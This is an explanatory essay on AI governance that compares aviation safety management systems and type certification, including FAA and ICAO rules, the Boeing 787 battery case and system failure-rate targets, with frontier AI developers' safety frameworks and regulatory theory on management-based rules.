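# Safety management systems with and without prescriptive certification: aviation and frontier AI

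## Safety management systems, aircraft certification and frontier AI frameworks

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal system for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and promoting safety. Aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services, certified airports and airlines that fly internationally must all run one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, establishes this requirement in Annex 19, a set of standards for its member states to turn into national law.

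Aviation regulators added the SMS duty to rules they already had. These underlying rules are the technical standards, design approvals, licences and operating rules that bind a company whatever its own risk assessment concludes. An airline with an exemplary SMS still may not carry passengers in an aircraft whose design no authority has approved, or use an unlicensed pilot.

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have begun to run something similar to an SMS. They list the model capabilities they consider dangerous, test for them, add safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Lawmakers have started to ask for this too. But no authority approves the design of a frontier model, and engineers have no agreed technical standard for building one. Can safety management work with very little of the certification and technical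 standards that accompany it in aviation?

### One hazard, from report to fix

An SMS has four parts: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) divides these into twelve elements, including appointing a safety manager and managing change. ICAO's council adopted the amendment in June 2025, and it is due to become applicable on 26 November 2026.

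An example makes these abstract terms easier to understand. *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote for the companies it regulates, describes a fictional operator called Flyslow Aviation whose tool room sometimes issues uncalibrated tools. A torque wrench that reads wrong can leave a bolt loose on an aircraft, and the wrench may look normal.

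In the safety policy, management sets objectives and assigns responsibilities. Flyslow names an accountable executive, who answers for the whole system. Its managers review their performance indicators and old audit reports, and decide to reduce the number of uncalibrated tools issued by 20 per cent. They publish the target in a revised policy and discuss it at staff meetings. The policy must also cover how employees report hazards. The FAA urges companies to let people admit errors without fear of reprisal, except in cases of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

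Safety risk management then begins when an employee reports that a technician has received an uncalibrated tool. The person responsible for the tool room (the "process owner", in FAA vocabulary) maps how the company controls its tools and looks for points where mistakes could occur. A hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably contribute to an accident or incident, and a risk combines the likelihood of that outcome with its severity. Flyslow has issued uncalibrated tools before, so the process owner treats a repeat as likely. Technicians use the tools on critical tasks, which raises the severity. On the company's risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, the risk is moderate.

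Risk ratings depend heavily on judgement. In the FAA's sample matrix, an occasional event rates medium if its consequences are "major" and high if they are "hazardous", the next category up. A higher rating can send the decision to a more senior manager. Yet the FAA leaves each company to define its own levels and advises against assuming the worst possible outcome. Two careful operators could therefore rate the same wrench differently and both comply.

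Flyslow's managers, process owners and employee representatives now work out the fixes. They will audit the tool-tracking software to make sure every entry is correct. At the start of each shift, someone will check the expiry dates and remove any expired tools. Signs in the tool room will remind technicians to check the dates themselves, and managers will get talking points for routine meetings. Before any of this takes effect, the company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the fixes have created a new hazard.

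Safety assurance checks whether the new procedure works. If uncalibrated tools keep turning up, the company must find out whether staff are following the procedure. If they are skipping the check at the start of the shift, the company corrects the practice, perhaps with training or closer supervision. If they do everything right and uncalibrated tools still get through, the procedure itself is at fault and goes back to risk management for redesign. Safety assurance also includes the employee reporting channel, through which the problem was first reported.

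Safety promotion is training and communication. The signs and the talking points already provide some of this. Technicians have to know how to file a report, and ICAO wants companies to announce new or changed procedures and explain the reasons for them.

Hazards can also affect more than one company. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the regulation that extended the SMS requirement to manufacturers and smaller operators, gives another example involving a badly calibrated tool, this time on an aircraft production line. An airline's pilots notice minor but repeated flight control problems and tell their managers, who report the hazard to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces it to the tool, corrects its calibration process, identifies the delivered aircraft that may have the fault and sends maintenance instructions to their operators. The agency argues that the problem might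 have gone unrecognised without an SMS. The regulator invented both examples to show how an SMS should work, so they are not evidence that real ones work that way.

### Three kinds of rule

Nobody at Flyslow has to work out what a correct reading is, because calibration compares a tool with a reference that ultimately comes from outside the company. The FAA lists its own requirements and manufacturers' technical data among the sources process owners use to spot hazards. How much an SMS can rely on such outside references depends on the rules around it, which differ in what they specify.

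A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must do or build, so that an inspector can check it directly. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)*, the handbook to Annex 19, uses runway markings as its example. Pilots have to read the markings correctly even at an airport they have never seen, so every airport must paint the same ones, and an inspector can check them with a drawing and a tape measure.

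A performance-based rule sets an outcome and leaves the method to the organisation. For example, ICAO requires an aeroplane to carry enough navigation equipment that, if any one item fails, it can still navigate with the rest. The standard does not list the equipment, because the right set depends on the aircraft's design. The operator must show the authority that its set is sufficient, often with data from the manufacturer.

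Management-based regulation requires an organisation to plan for and manage its own risks, without specifying a method or a measured outcome. For example, Annex 19 requires a company to develop and maintain a process to identify the hazards of its products or services. The company decides what the process looks like and how many hazards it should find.

ICAO classes the hazard-identification rule as "performance-based", and the FAA uses the same label for its whole SMS regulation. Rules under this label differ in how clearly compliance can be tested, which matters a good deal for AI. With navigation equipment, an engineer can remove one item and check whether the aircraft can still navigate. A hazard-identification process has no test as clear. ICAO suggests that inspectors evaluate the volume, types and significance of the hazards a company has found, but a short list could mean that the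 company has few hazards or that it has failed to notice them.

ICAO acknowledges that a company may be able to show that it has a hazard reporting system, and so satisfy the wording of the rule, without being able to show that the system works. Inspectors need more skill to catch this than to check runway markings, and authorities need more money, because every company's system is different.

### What binds an airline regardless

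A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design. US law requires the FAA to issue one when it finds that the product "is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the applicable standards. A manufacturer needs that finding however confident it is in its own risk assessment.

A pilot licence applies the same idea to a person. The authority confirms that the pilot has the knowledge, skill and medical fitness for the job before the pilot may fly under the licence.

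Operating rules govern the use of approved aircraft and the work of licensed pilots. For example, ICAO combines the prescriptive and management approaches in its rules on flight and duty hours. Every state must set limits on these hours. A state may also let airlines use a fatigue risk management system, which gives them flexibility outside the fixed limits, provided that the state can oversee it properly. An airline that lacks the expertise to run such a system stays within the fixed limits.

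The FAA is more direct about the SMS as a whole, warning companies that an SMS "is not a substitute for compliance" with other federal regulations and that SMS requirements add to their existing obligations.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards they require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. The details differ and change often, but in general the developer sets a capability threshold, tests the model against it, applies safeguards and then makes a decision about release.

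A capability threshold is an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model had it. A typical example is the ability to give real help to a person with basic scientific training who is trying to make a biological weapon. Developers set thresholds in advance so that commercial pressure in the week of a launch does not determine them.

Developers use tests, called evaluations, to estimate how close a model is to a capability threshold. Specialists may ask the model laboratory troubleshooting questions, or compare novices who use it with novices who have only a search engine. They also have to try hard to draw out the ability, since a model that fails a cursory test may pass a more thorough one.

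If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer applies safeguards. Some restrict use by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out dangerous answers and checking who gets access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy without the filters.

Senior people at the company then review the test results and safeguards and decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions or hold it back. Some developers set out their reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

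A frontier AI framework resembles the safety management system in the tool room example. The threshold identifies a hazard, the tests help to analyse the risk, the safeguards are the controls, and somebody with authority accepts the remaining risk. But the developer has no outside reference, because it writes the threshold, chooses the test and sets the pass mark itself. The equivalent in the tool room would be Flyslow deciding for itself what a correct reading was.

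Developers also have no past accidents to consult when they estimate the likelihood of the gravest harms in a frontier framework, such as a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Flyslow, by contrast, knew that uncalibrated tools had gone out before, and the FAA suggests that operators estimate likelihood using accident statistics, failure data and equipment reliability data.

### Three answers

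One view is that a safety management system (SMS) cannot keep frontier AI safe without underlying rules, because an SMS is a way of meeting a baseline and then improving on it, and a company without a baseline has nothing to manage towards. ICAO's wording gives this view some support. In a note to Annex 19, ICAO describes compliance with safety regulations as "the foundation for the implementation of an SMS", and in the opening chapter of its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) it credits aviation's existing safety record to the traditional, compliance-based approach. These passages are good evidence of what regulators intended, but weaker evidence that a management system fails on its own, because ICAO wrote them for an industry that already had the rules. Better evidence would come from checking whether hazards went unnoticed in places where regulators cut back inspection or detailed rules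 and relied on management systems instead.

A milder answer is that management systems do some good alone but need criteria from outside the company to be fully effective. A company that looks for hazards will find some that nobody else would have found. It also has an incentive to rate them low, and an inspector with no standard to judge the rating against can do little more than confirm that the paperwork exists. An agreed test method, or a threshold set by someone other than the developer, might be enough without full design approval. If this is right, studies of management systems should find real benefits, but smaller ones where outsiders check only the documents.

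Others treat the absence of standards as the reason to use management systems. A regulator can prescribe runway markings because people know what good markings look like, and it can demand spare navigation equipment because an engineer can check the outcome. When a technology is too new for either kind of rule, the regulator can still require the company to search for hazards, write down what it finds and act on it. The FAA makes a similar argument about aviation companies, which it considers best placed to prevent accidents because they are "closest to the hazards" and know most about their own operations and products. This is probably even more true of AI developers, because outsiders can often study their models only through a restricted interface. Writing a standard too early could also force every developer to run the wrong test for years.

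Some of these positions are compatible, since management systems could be the best tool available for now and still perform poorly until somebody outside supplies criteria. But people who think a system without underlying rules cannot work do disagree with people who would rely on one until standards exist. Much of that disagreement depends on whether such a system gives weak protection or false protection, because a company that wrongly believes it has a danger under control may take risks it would otherwise have refused. A government that expects false protection has reason to hold models back until it has standards to approve them against, while one that expects weak protection has reason to require the frameworks now and use what developers learn from them to write the standards later.

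## How aviation rules combine design approval with safety management

US officials approved aircraft designs and licensed pilots for almost 80 years before they began to promote safety management systems. Both kinds of duty now apply, and the legal texts show which one prevails when they conflict. The older rules are also less prescriptive than people outside aviation often assume.

### From the first type certificate to the first SMS rule

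The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the US Department of Commerce in charge of aircraft safety and pilot licensing. The department issued its first type certificate on 29 March 1927, for the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, and its first pilot licence eight days later. By the late 1930s the government had collected its standards for aircraft, crews and airlines in the Civil Air Regulations. ICAO adopted international standards for licensing, operations and airworthiness in 1948 and 1949. Part 25, the FAA's current design code for large aeroplanes, took effect in 1965.

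Officials wrote many of these rules after accidents. The FAA describes the historical approach as "the reactive analysis of past accidents", followed by a correction to prevent a repeat. This works well for a wing that broke or an exit that passengers could not open, but less well for a company that holds every certificate it needs and ignores its mechanics' complaints. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, first recommended safety management systems (SMS) in 1997, for shipping. It blamed organisational failings in several later investigations, and between 2007 and 2021 it issued 18 recommendations on SMS in aviation.

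The FAA's *Safety Management System Doctrine* (2006) committed the agency's safety offices to paying more attention to the management systems behind technical standards, while continuing to issue and apply the standards themselves. Companies could join a voluntary SMS trial from 2007. In 2009 the FAA asked the public whether it should require airlines, manufacturers, repair stations and flight schools to have an SMS. In August 2010 Congress ordered the agency to require one of all airlines, and the FAA set the other groups aside to meet Congress's deadline.

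ICAO's council adopted Annex 19 in February 2013, and it became applicable that November. ICAO based it largely on safety management provisions already in its annexes on licensing, operations, airworthiness, air traffic services, accident investigation and airports. The international SMS duty therefore existed in the technical annexes before it had a separate annex.

In the United States, the airline rule followed in January 2015, and by 2018 every airline had an SMS that the FAA found acceptable. Larger airports came under a similar rule in 2023. Manufacturers and charter operators were not covered until April 2024, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had led Congress to require the change for manufacturers. Existing firms in both groups have until 28 May 2027 to put their systems in place.

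After eight decades of certification, regulators concluded that technical standards were not enough. They began to require safety management systems as well, but only from companies that already needed certificates to do business.

ICAO recently allowed a partial exception. Its 2025 amendment to Annex 19 recommends that states consider requiring an SMS in sectors the annex does not otherwise cover, and the covering letter mentions ground handlers, the firms that load, fuel and tow aircraft. Many states do not certify these firms, so ICAO evidently thinks an SMS can help a company that has no certificate. However, much of the rulebook still applies to ground handlers indirectly, because they work on certified aircraft for certified airlines, which must stay within the manufacturer's loading limits.

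### How a design gets its certificate

The Boeing 787, a long-haul airliner with a largely composite structure, went through each step of US type certification.

Boeing applied to the FAA for design approval in March 2003. An applicant submits drawings and basic data, and the design generally has to meet the standards in force on the application date. This protects the manufacturer from rule changes partway through a project. For a large aeroplane, the protection lasts five years, after which the company must apply again or seek an extension, and may have to meet newer standards.

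The FAA next settles the certification basis, the list of standards and special conditions that this design must meet. Most of the 787's list came from part 25. An applicant can ask for an exemption from a standard, or argue that another feature of the design makes up for not meeting it, and the FAA decides in both cases.

When a design has a novel feature that existing standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes **special conditions** for it, normally after inviting public comment. The agency had written its battery rules around lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries, but the 787 carried large lithium-ion ones. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions that, among other things, required Boeing to design the batteries so that overheating could not become self-sustaining.

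Special conditions are probably the most useful part of the process for a regulator of frontier AI, because so much about a frontier model is novel. But US law requires special conditions to provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. The FAA could ask whether a lithium-ion battery would be as safe as part 25 already required batteries to be. An AI regulator could copy the procedure, but it would have no existing standard to define the required level of safety.

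For each item on the list, the applicant and the FAA agree on a means of compliance, which is an analysis, test or procedure that the agency accepts as showing that the design meets the standard. The FAA publishes methods it has accepted before, and applicants may propose others. Choosing a method takes considerable engineering judgement, because passing a poorly chosen test can be weak evidence that the design meets the standard.

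Part 25 requires an aeroplane's structure to withstand, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In March 2010 Boeing loaded a 787 airframe to that level, which bent the wings upwards by about 25 feet. Aircraft must also undergo flight tests, and one with a new type of turbine engine must fly for at least 300 hours to show that it works reliably. The FAA reviews the results, but it authorises manufacturers' employees to make many of the detailed findings on its behalf.

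To issue the 787's type certificate in August 2011, the FAA had to find that the design met every item on its certification basis and that no feature made the aircraft unsafe. The second requirement lets the agency refuse an unsafe design even if it meets every written standard. The type certificate covers only the design. Boeing needs separate approval for its production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

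The FAA keeps control over a design after approving it. When it finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair, modify or stop flying them. In January 2013 the battery of a parked 787 caught fire in Boston, and nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery failed. The FAA grounded the U.S. 787 fleet the same day. It let the aircraft fly again in April, after Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

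The NTSB later blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and the FAA for not noticing the omission during certification. The special conditions covered the right hazard, but the FAA approved a battery that did not control it. Certification still provided a list of every aircraft with the approved design and the legal power to ground them all within hours.

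### One in a billion flight hours

Most of part 25 deals with particular parts of an aeroplane, but section 25.1309 applies to its systems generally, including electrical power, hydraulics and flight controls. It requires that failures with worse consequences be less likely. FAA guidance sorts failure conditions by severity and gives a rough probability limit for each category. A "major" condition, such as one that greatly increases the crew's workload, may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). For a "hazardous" condition, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, the limit is 10⁻⁷. A "catastrophic" condition, which would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board, must be "extremely improbable", or no more likely than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

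The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose rule closely resembles the American one, explains in its guidance where the last figure comes from. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft system failures accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a combined limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures.

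No one could check a design against that total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA's guidance acknowledges that the figure of one hundred conditions was arbitrary, but the overall target is based on a real accident record. The target also allows for some accidents. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will accumulate 90 million hours. If all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, that fleet would have about nine catastrophic accidents. Real designs should do better because most conditions fall well below the limit.

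No test programme can directly confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, and the minimum test for a new aircraft and engine is 300 hours. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and use those rates to calculate how often several would fail together.

Suppose that an aeroplane has two channels that can each operate a vital control, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is:

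10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

The design passes with a factor of ten to spare, but small changes in the assumptions can use up the margin.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every channel, per flight hour | Meets 10⁻⁹? |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent channels, one-hour flight | 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
| Two independent channels, ten-hour flight | 10⁻⁹ | Just |
| Two channels, with the backup checked every 1,000 hours | about 5 × 10⁻⁸ | No |
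| Two channels, 1 per cent of failures shared | about 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Three channels, 1 per cent of failures shared | about 10⁻⁷ | No |

On a ten-hour flight, each channel has ten times as long to fail. The chance of losing both during the flight is 10⁻⁸, which averages 10⁻⁹ per hour, exactly the limit.

A backup that can fail without anyone noticing is more dangerous. If mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5 per cent chance that it has already failed when the main channel fails. The combined failure rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the allowed rate. More frequent testing can reduce it, and the FAA can make the test interval a mandatory maintenance requirement.

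Shared causes contribute most to the risk of losing both channels. Suppose that 1 per cent of a channel's failures come from causes that disable both channels at once, such as a power surge, a flood in the equipment bay or the same mistake in both sets of software. One per cent of 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. A third identical channel would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. To meet the target with two channels, engineers would have to show that fewer than about one in 11,000 of a channel's failures has a shared cause. They try to do this by separating the wiring, using different power supplies and sometimes having different teams build the channels.

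The calculation is therefore only as reliable as the argument that the channels are independent, and that argument can be wrong if nobody thinks of a cause that would make them fail together. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be, and in 2024 the FAA wrote this rule into section 25.1309 itself. Manufacturers' estimates can be far too low. Boeing had predicted that a 787 battery would produce smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the fleet had two such events in its first 100,000 hours, at least 200 times the predicted rate.

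Section 25.1309 and an SMS both involve comparing the severity of a hazard with its likelihood. Under an SMS the company writes its own risk matrix, but under section 25.1309 the government defines the severity categories and sets the maximum rate for each one. A manufacturer can still argue that its channels are independent, but it cannot decide that 10⁻⁷ is an acceptable rate for a catastrophic failure.

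The two also depend on each other in practice. The 0.5 per cent figure holds only if mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours with working equipment, and the 10⁻⁵ figure holds only if the components last as long in service as they did in the laboratory. A type certificate cannot guarantee either condition. A good SMS should pick up a missed check or an unexpected run of failures, which the airline can then report to the manufacturer.

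### How much of the rulebook is prescriptive

Section 25.1309 is a performance-based rule. It sets an outcome and leaves the design, including the number of channels, to the manufacturer. The common contrast between prescriptive certification and flexible safety management is therefore only partly right.

Part 25 contains rules of several types, sometimes on the same subject. For example, a standard "Type I" emergency exit must be at least 24 inches wide and 48 inches high, which an inspector can check by measuring it. The manufacturer of an aeroplane with more than 44 passenger seats must also show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using half of the exits. This second rule sets an outcome, but it also specifies the test in detail, including the darkness outside the aircraft and the mix of ages among the volunteers.

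Software is a harder case because engineers cannot measure a failure rate for a design error as they can for a pump that wears out. The FAA accepts DO-178C, an industry standard, as a means of compliance. The standard sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects. Most concern the development process, such as whether engineers have traced each requirement to a test. Software certification therefore comes close to management-based regulation, but an outside body lists the objectives, the possible harm determines how many apply, and the aircraft does not get its certificate until the FAA or its delegates accept the evidence.

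The FAA calls its SMS rules performance-based, but during the 2023 consultation several groups representing smaller operators complained that the rules were too prescriptive for them. The agency kept the requirements but excused pilots who work alone from some of them, including parts of the employee reporting requirements, which make little sense for a company with one employee.

Aviation rules leave manufacturers a great deal of freedom in how they design their products, but don't let them choose the criterion or, in most cases, decide for themselves whether they have met it. For frontier AI, who sets the criterion and who judges compliance probably matter more than whether the rules are prescriptive or flexible.

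### When a company's risk assessment conflicts with a rule

An airline's approved minimum equipment list states which equipment may be out of order on a flight and on what conditions. If the list does not permit a flight, the airline cannot use its SMS to conclude that the risk is low and fly anyway. If the list does permit it, the SMS may still give the airline reason to cancel, perhaps because the weather is bad and the crew is new to the route.

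The FAA instructs its inspectors along these lines in a handbook called Order 8900.1. One chapter, *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2026), explains what the FAA's ban on using an SMS as a substitute for compliance covers. A company may not accept a risk instead of complying, bypass the formal exemption process or delay a correction that the FAA has required. An airline that thinks a rule is pointless must ask for an exemption, and the FAA decides whether to grant it. The ban was already in the July 2025 version of the chapter.

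In the same paragraphs, the agency tells inspectors that an SMS is not "a separate system built alongside or on top of other business systems". This statement is about how a company organises its work, so it is compatible with the idea that regulators added the SMS to older rules. The FAA does not want a safety department to fill in risk forms while the managers who run the airline make decisions without reading them. The FAA's *Safety Management System* (2026), the handbook's general chapter, assigns risk acceptance to process owners, who can accept a risk within their own area unless a rule has already settled the matter.

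The FAA also describes the main purpose of an SMS as helping a company comply with regulations and manage its operational risks. For an AI developer with no technical regulations to follow, much of the first part would not apply. ICAO (2016) similarly told states that implementing Annex 19 successfully depends on complying with its other annexes. In an appendix to Annex 19, ICAO lists eight elements of a working oversight system, including specific regulations, qualified inspectors, certification and continuing surveillance, and describes them as the foundation of a state's safety programme. On this view, a country needs an inspectorate before it adopts SMS rules.

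An SMS can still give a company some freedom. ICAO wants states to specify when a company with an SMS may resolve certain safety problems internally, to the authority's satisfaction, which may spare it a formal enforcement case. The rule stays the same, but the regulator may respond differently to a breach because it trusts the company to find and fix the cause. This trust benefits both the company and the regulator, though the regulator can easily place it in a company that doesn't deserve it.

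The FAA checks some safety management systems (SMSs) more thoroughly than others before relying on them. It evaluates the SMS of a new airline or charter company before certifying the company. An existing charter operator only has to submit a declaration of compliance, signed by a senior manager, that gives the company's name, address and certificate number and states that it has an SMS that meets the rules. The operator does not have to attach a manual, and if it does, the inspector does not have to evaluate it at that point. The FAA acknowledges receipt, explains that this is not approval or acceptance of the system, and uses later inspections to check how the SMS performs.

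Aircraft designs, by contrast, must be approved before airlines can carry passengers in them. A signed statement from Boeing that the 787 met part 25 would not be enough, even if inspectors were to check it later. The FAA can accept a charter operator's declaration about its SMS and check it afterwards partly because the operator already flies certified aircraft with licensed pilots, and those protections remain if the SMS turns out to exist only on paper. A frontier AI developer that publishes a safety framework and then releases a model is making a similar declaration, but with far less other protection in place if the declaration is wrong.

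### Fixed limits and the fatigue alternative

The rules on crew fatigue show how a regulator can offer a management system as an alternative to a fixed limit while keeping the limit. States must set limits on flight time, the length of duty periods and rest, and ICAO requires them to base these limits on scientific principles and operational experience. Under the optional fatigue risk management system, an airline collects data on crew fatigue and designs its schedules accordingly.

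If the state offers this option, an airline can stay within the fixed limits on all its flights, use a fatigue system for all of them, or use the system for some and the limits for the rest. For example, it might develop a fatigue system for one very long route where the fixed limits fit badly, and keep those limits everywhere else.

In the United States, a two-pilot crew on a passenger airline may normally fly for up to nine hours if they report for duty during the day, and eight if they report at night. They must have at least ten hours of rest beforehand. An airline may depart from these limits only under an FAA-approved fatigue management system that protects against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the standard rules do.

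It is hard to tell whether a new system gives equal protection, but the airline and the FAA at least know what to compare. They can collect sleep records and measure reaction times on a schedule that meets the limits, then do the same on the proposed one. The nine-hour limit may be crude, since it ignores how well a particular pilot slept, and a better system could well be safer. But the limit gives the airline a standard to beat, and it still applies to any company that cannot show it has done so.

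The fatigue rules are therefore good evidence that a management system works best alongside outside criteria, since ICAO and the FAA could have let airlines manage fatigue entirely by themselves but chose not to. The rules are weaker evidence that the criteria must be precise. The limits are round numbers that took decades of argument to settle, and they can serve as a comparison without being the best possible. An AI regulator might likewise start with a rough standard test and let a developer use its own method once the developer had shown that it detected dangerous capabilities at least as well.

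### What flexible rules demand of the regulator

ICAO encourages performance-based regulation, but it advises states to consider how mature the industry is before they write such rules, including the maturity of individual companies and their SMS. It cautions that having an SMS does not automatically enable a company to meet a demanding performance-based rule.

Inspectors who judge a management system have to understand how the company operates, analyse its safety data and decide whether its performance is good enough. ICAO tells states that they may have to retrain their inspectors or hire new ones, and that they should review their budgets as they take on the extra work. It also suggests that they write guidance or publish acceptable means of compliance so that companies know what would satisfy the authority, which restores some of the detail that the flexible rule left out.

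Enforcement is also harder under a fatigue system. If the limit is nine hours and a pilot flew for ten, the inspector can prove the breach from the flight records, unless an exception applies. Under a fatigue system, the same flight may be legal, and the inspector has to show that the airline's method does not control fatigue. The airline will have more data than the inspector and probably more specialists. ICAO suggests that regulators consult their enforcement agencies while drafting such rules, to make sure the rules are enforceable.

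An aviation authority that finds a company's fatigue system inadequate can put the company back on the fixed limits the next day. A frontier AI regulator that relied on management systems alone would have no fixed limits to fall back on. It would need the same rare expertise to find a developer's system inadequate, and would probably face a richer and better-informed company. It could then order the developer to improve its framework or try to stop the release, but without an agreed standard, either decision would be hard to defend in court.

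## What regulatory theory predicts where technical standards are missing

Food inspectors and chemical safety agencies also require companies to manage their own risks, often because the regulators could not write a better rule. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) used such cases in *Management-Based Regulation* to work out when this approach is likely to succeed. Their account suggests that frontier AI is a natural candidate for management-based rules, but it also explains why those rules could fail there.

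### When each kind of rule works

A company plans, acts and produces results, and a regulator can intervene at any of these stages. Prescriptive rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", govern what the company does. Performance-based rules govern the results, and management-based rules govern the planning.

Prescriptive rules work best when companies resemble one another and their technology changes slowly. The regulator can then study a problem once, find a good solution and require it everywhere. Performance-based rules work best when the regulator can cheaply measure the harm or something closely correlated with it. For example, if a regulator can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from a plant's inputs, it does not need a detector on every chimney.

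Management-based rules suit problems where regulators can't readily measure the result and firms differ too much for one required method. US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can find bacteria, but the meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. Plants also differ too much for one set of required equipment to suit them all. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told each plant to map its process, find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records.

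A company can usually find out how its own process might go wrong more cheaply than the government can. A regulator that can neither prescribe precautions nor measure results may therefore still gain by requiring the company to look for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer call this gain "potential" because it depends on whether the regulator can make companies plan seriously and then carry out their plans.

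### How frontier AI fits

Frontier developers resemble one another far more than meat plants do. There are only a handful of them, and they train large neural networks with broadly similar methods. But this similarity is not enough for a regulator to write prescriptive rules for them.

AI technology changes too quickly for specific technical rules to stay current. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it. Developers relied on this method to make models refuse harmful requests, but later research suggested that intervening in a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A regulator that had required the older method would have needed to rewrite its rule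 within a few years.

The most serious harms are also hard to measure, since a regulator cannot wait for a pandemic to learn that a safeguard has failed. Governments have used the amount of computation used to train a model as a substitute measure. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that need extra scrutiny. Computation is only a rough guide to capability, and capability is only a rough guide to risk, so Schuett and colleagues treat such thresholds as a first filter to determine who must carry out a fuller assessment.

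Regulators can measure some lesser outcomes, such as how often skilled testers get past a model's refusals. Coglianese and Lazer allow for mixed cases, in which a regulator divides a problem and uses a different kind of rule for each part. A performance-based rule could cover resistance to known attacks, and a management-based rule could cover dangers that nobody can yet measure.

The worst risks from frontier AI are therefore the kind for which Coglianese and Lazer would use management-based rules. But they reach that answer largely by elimination, and they warn that whatever stops a government from prescribing a technology or measuring a result may also stop it from recognising good management.

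Their own examples also had more support from other rules than the theory might suggest. The Department of Agriculture set limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* alongside its planning rule. After a chemical plant accident in Bhopal killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, Congress told the US workplace safety agency to list dangerous chemicals and require safety management from companies that held more than a set amount of them. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals comes closest to pure planning, since companies need not carry out the plans they write, but those companies already had to obey ordinary pollution rules. These cases are fair evidence that management-based rules can work without a prescribed technology, but much weaker evidence of how such rules work when the regulator has defined neither the hazard nor an acceptable result.

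### The case for starting with management systems

More than twenty years later, Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum applied the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They compare fixed rules to a guardrail along a road, which helps only if somebody knows where the road goes. They prefer a leash, which lets a dog explore but needs a person to hold it. Under their approach, a company would document its system's purpose, search for ways it could fail, possibly hire people to attack it, and keep monitoring it after release.

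Coglianese and Crum give an example of how a fixed rule can go wrong. A ban on using race as a variable may not prevent discrimination, because a model can pick up much the same information from postcodes. The ban could even make matters worse by preventing developers from checking for the bias. Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules for well-understood problems. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

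Much of their argument rests on the variety of AI, which includes cancer screening, film recommendations and self-driving cars. The argument is weaker for a law that covers only a few developers of similar models, although a single frontier model has many uses and its successor may work differently. They concede that companies may "go through the motions", so they want audits and, in some cases, regulatory approval of a company's plan.

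They illustrate the value of outside review with a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. An automated test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never identified her as one. They suggest that a reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, but the reviewer would have needed some idea of how much night testing was enough.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, published a different argument for regulating the developer as a business, with less weight on rules for particular models or uses. The argument is that the most important task for now is to reduce uncertainty about the risks, and that officials have the best chance to learn by overseeing the whole company. A management system could then be worth requiring even if it prevented few accidents at first, provided that the regulator saw what the company found.

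Schuett and colleagues propose that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, while regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers comply. Regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments should urgently build their own expertise and replace principles with specific rules as good practice emerges. They could introduce some rules immediately, including a list of the information developers must report about their models.

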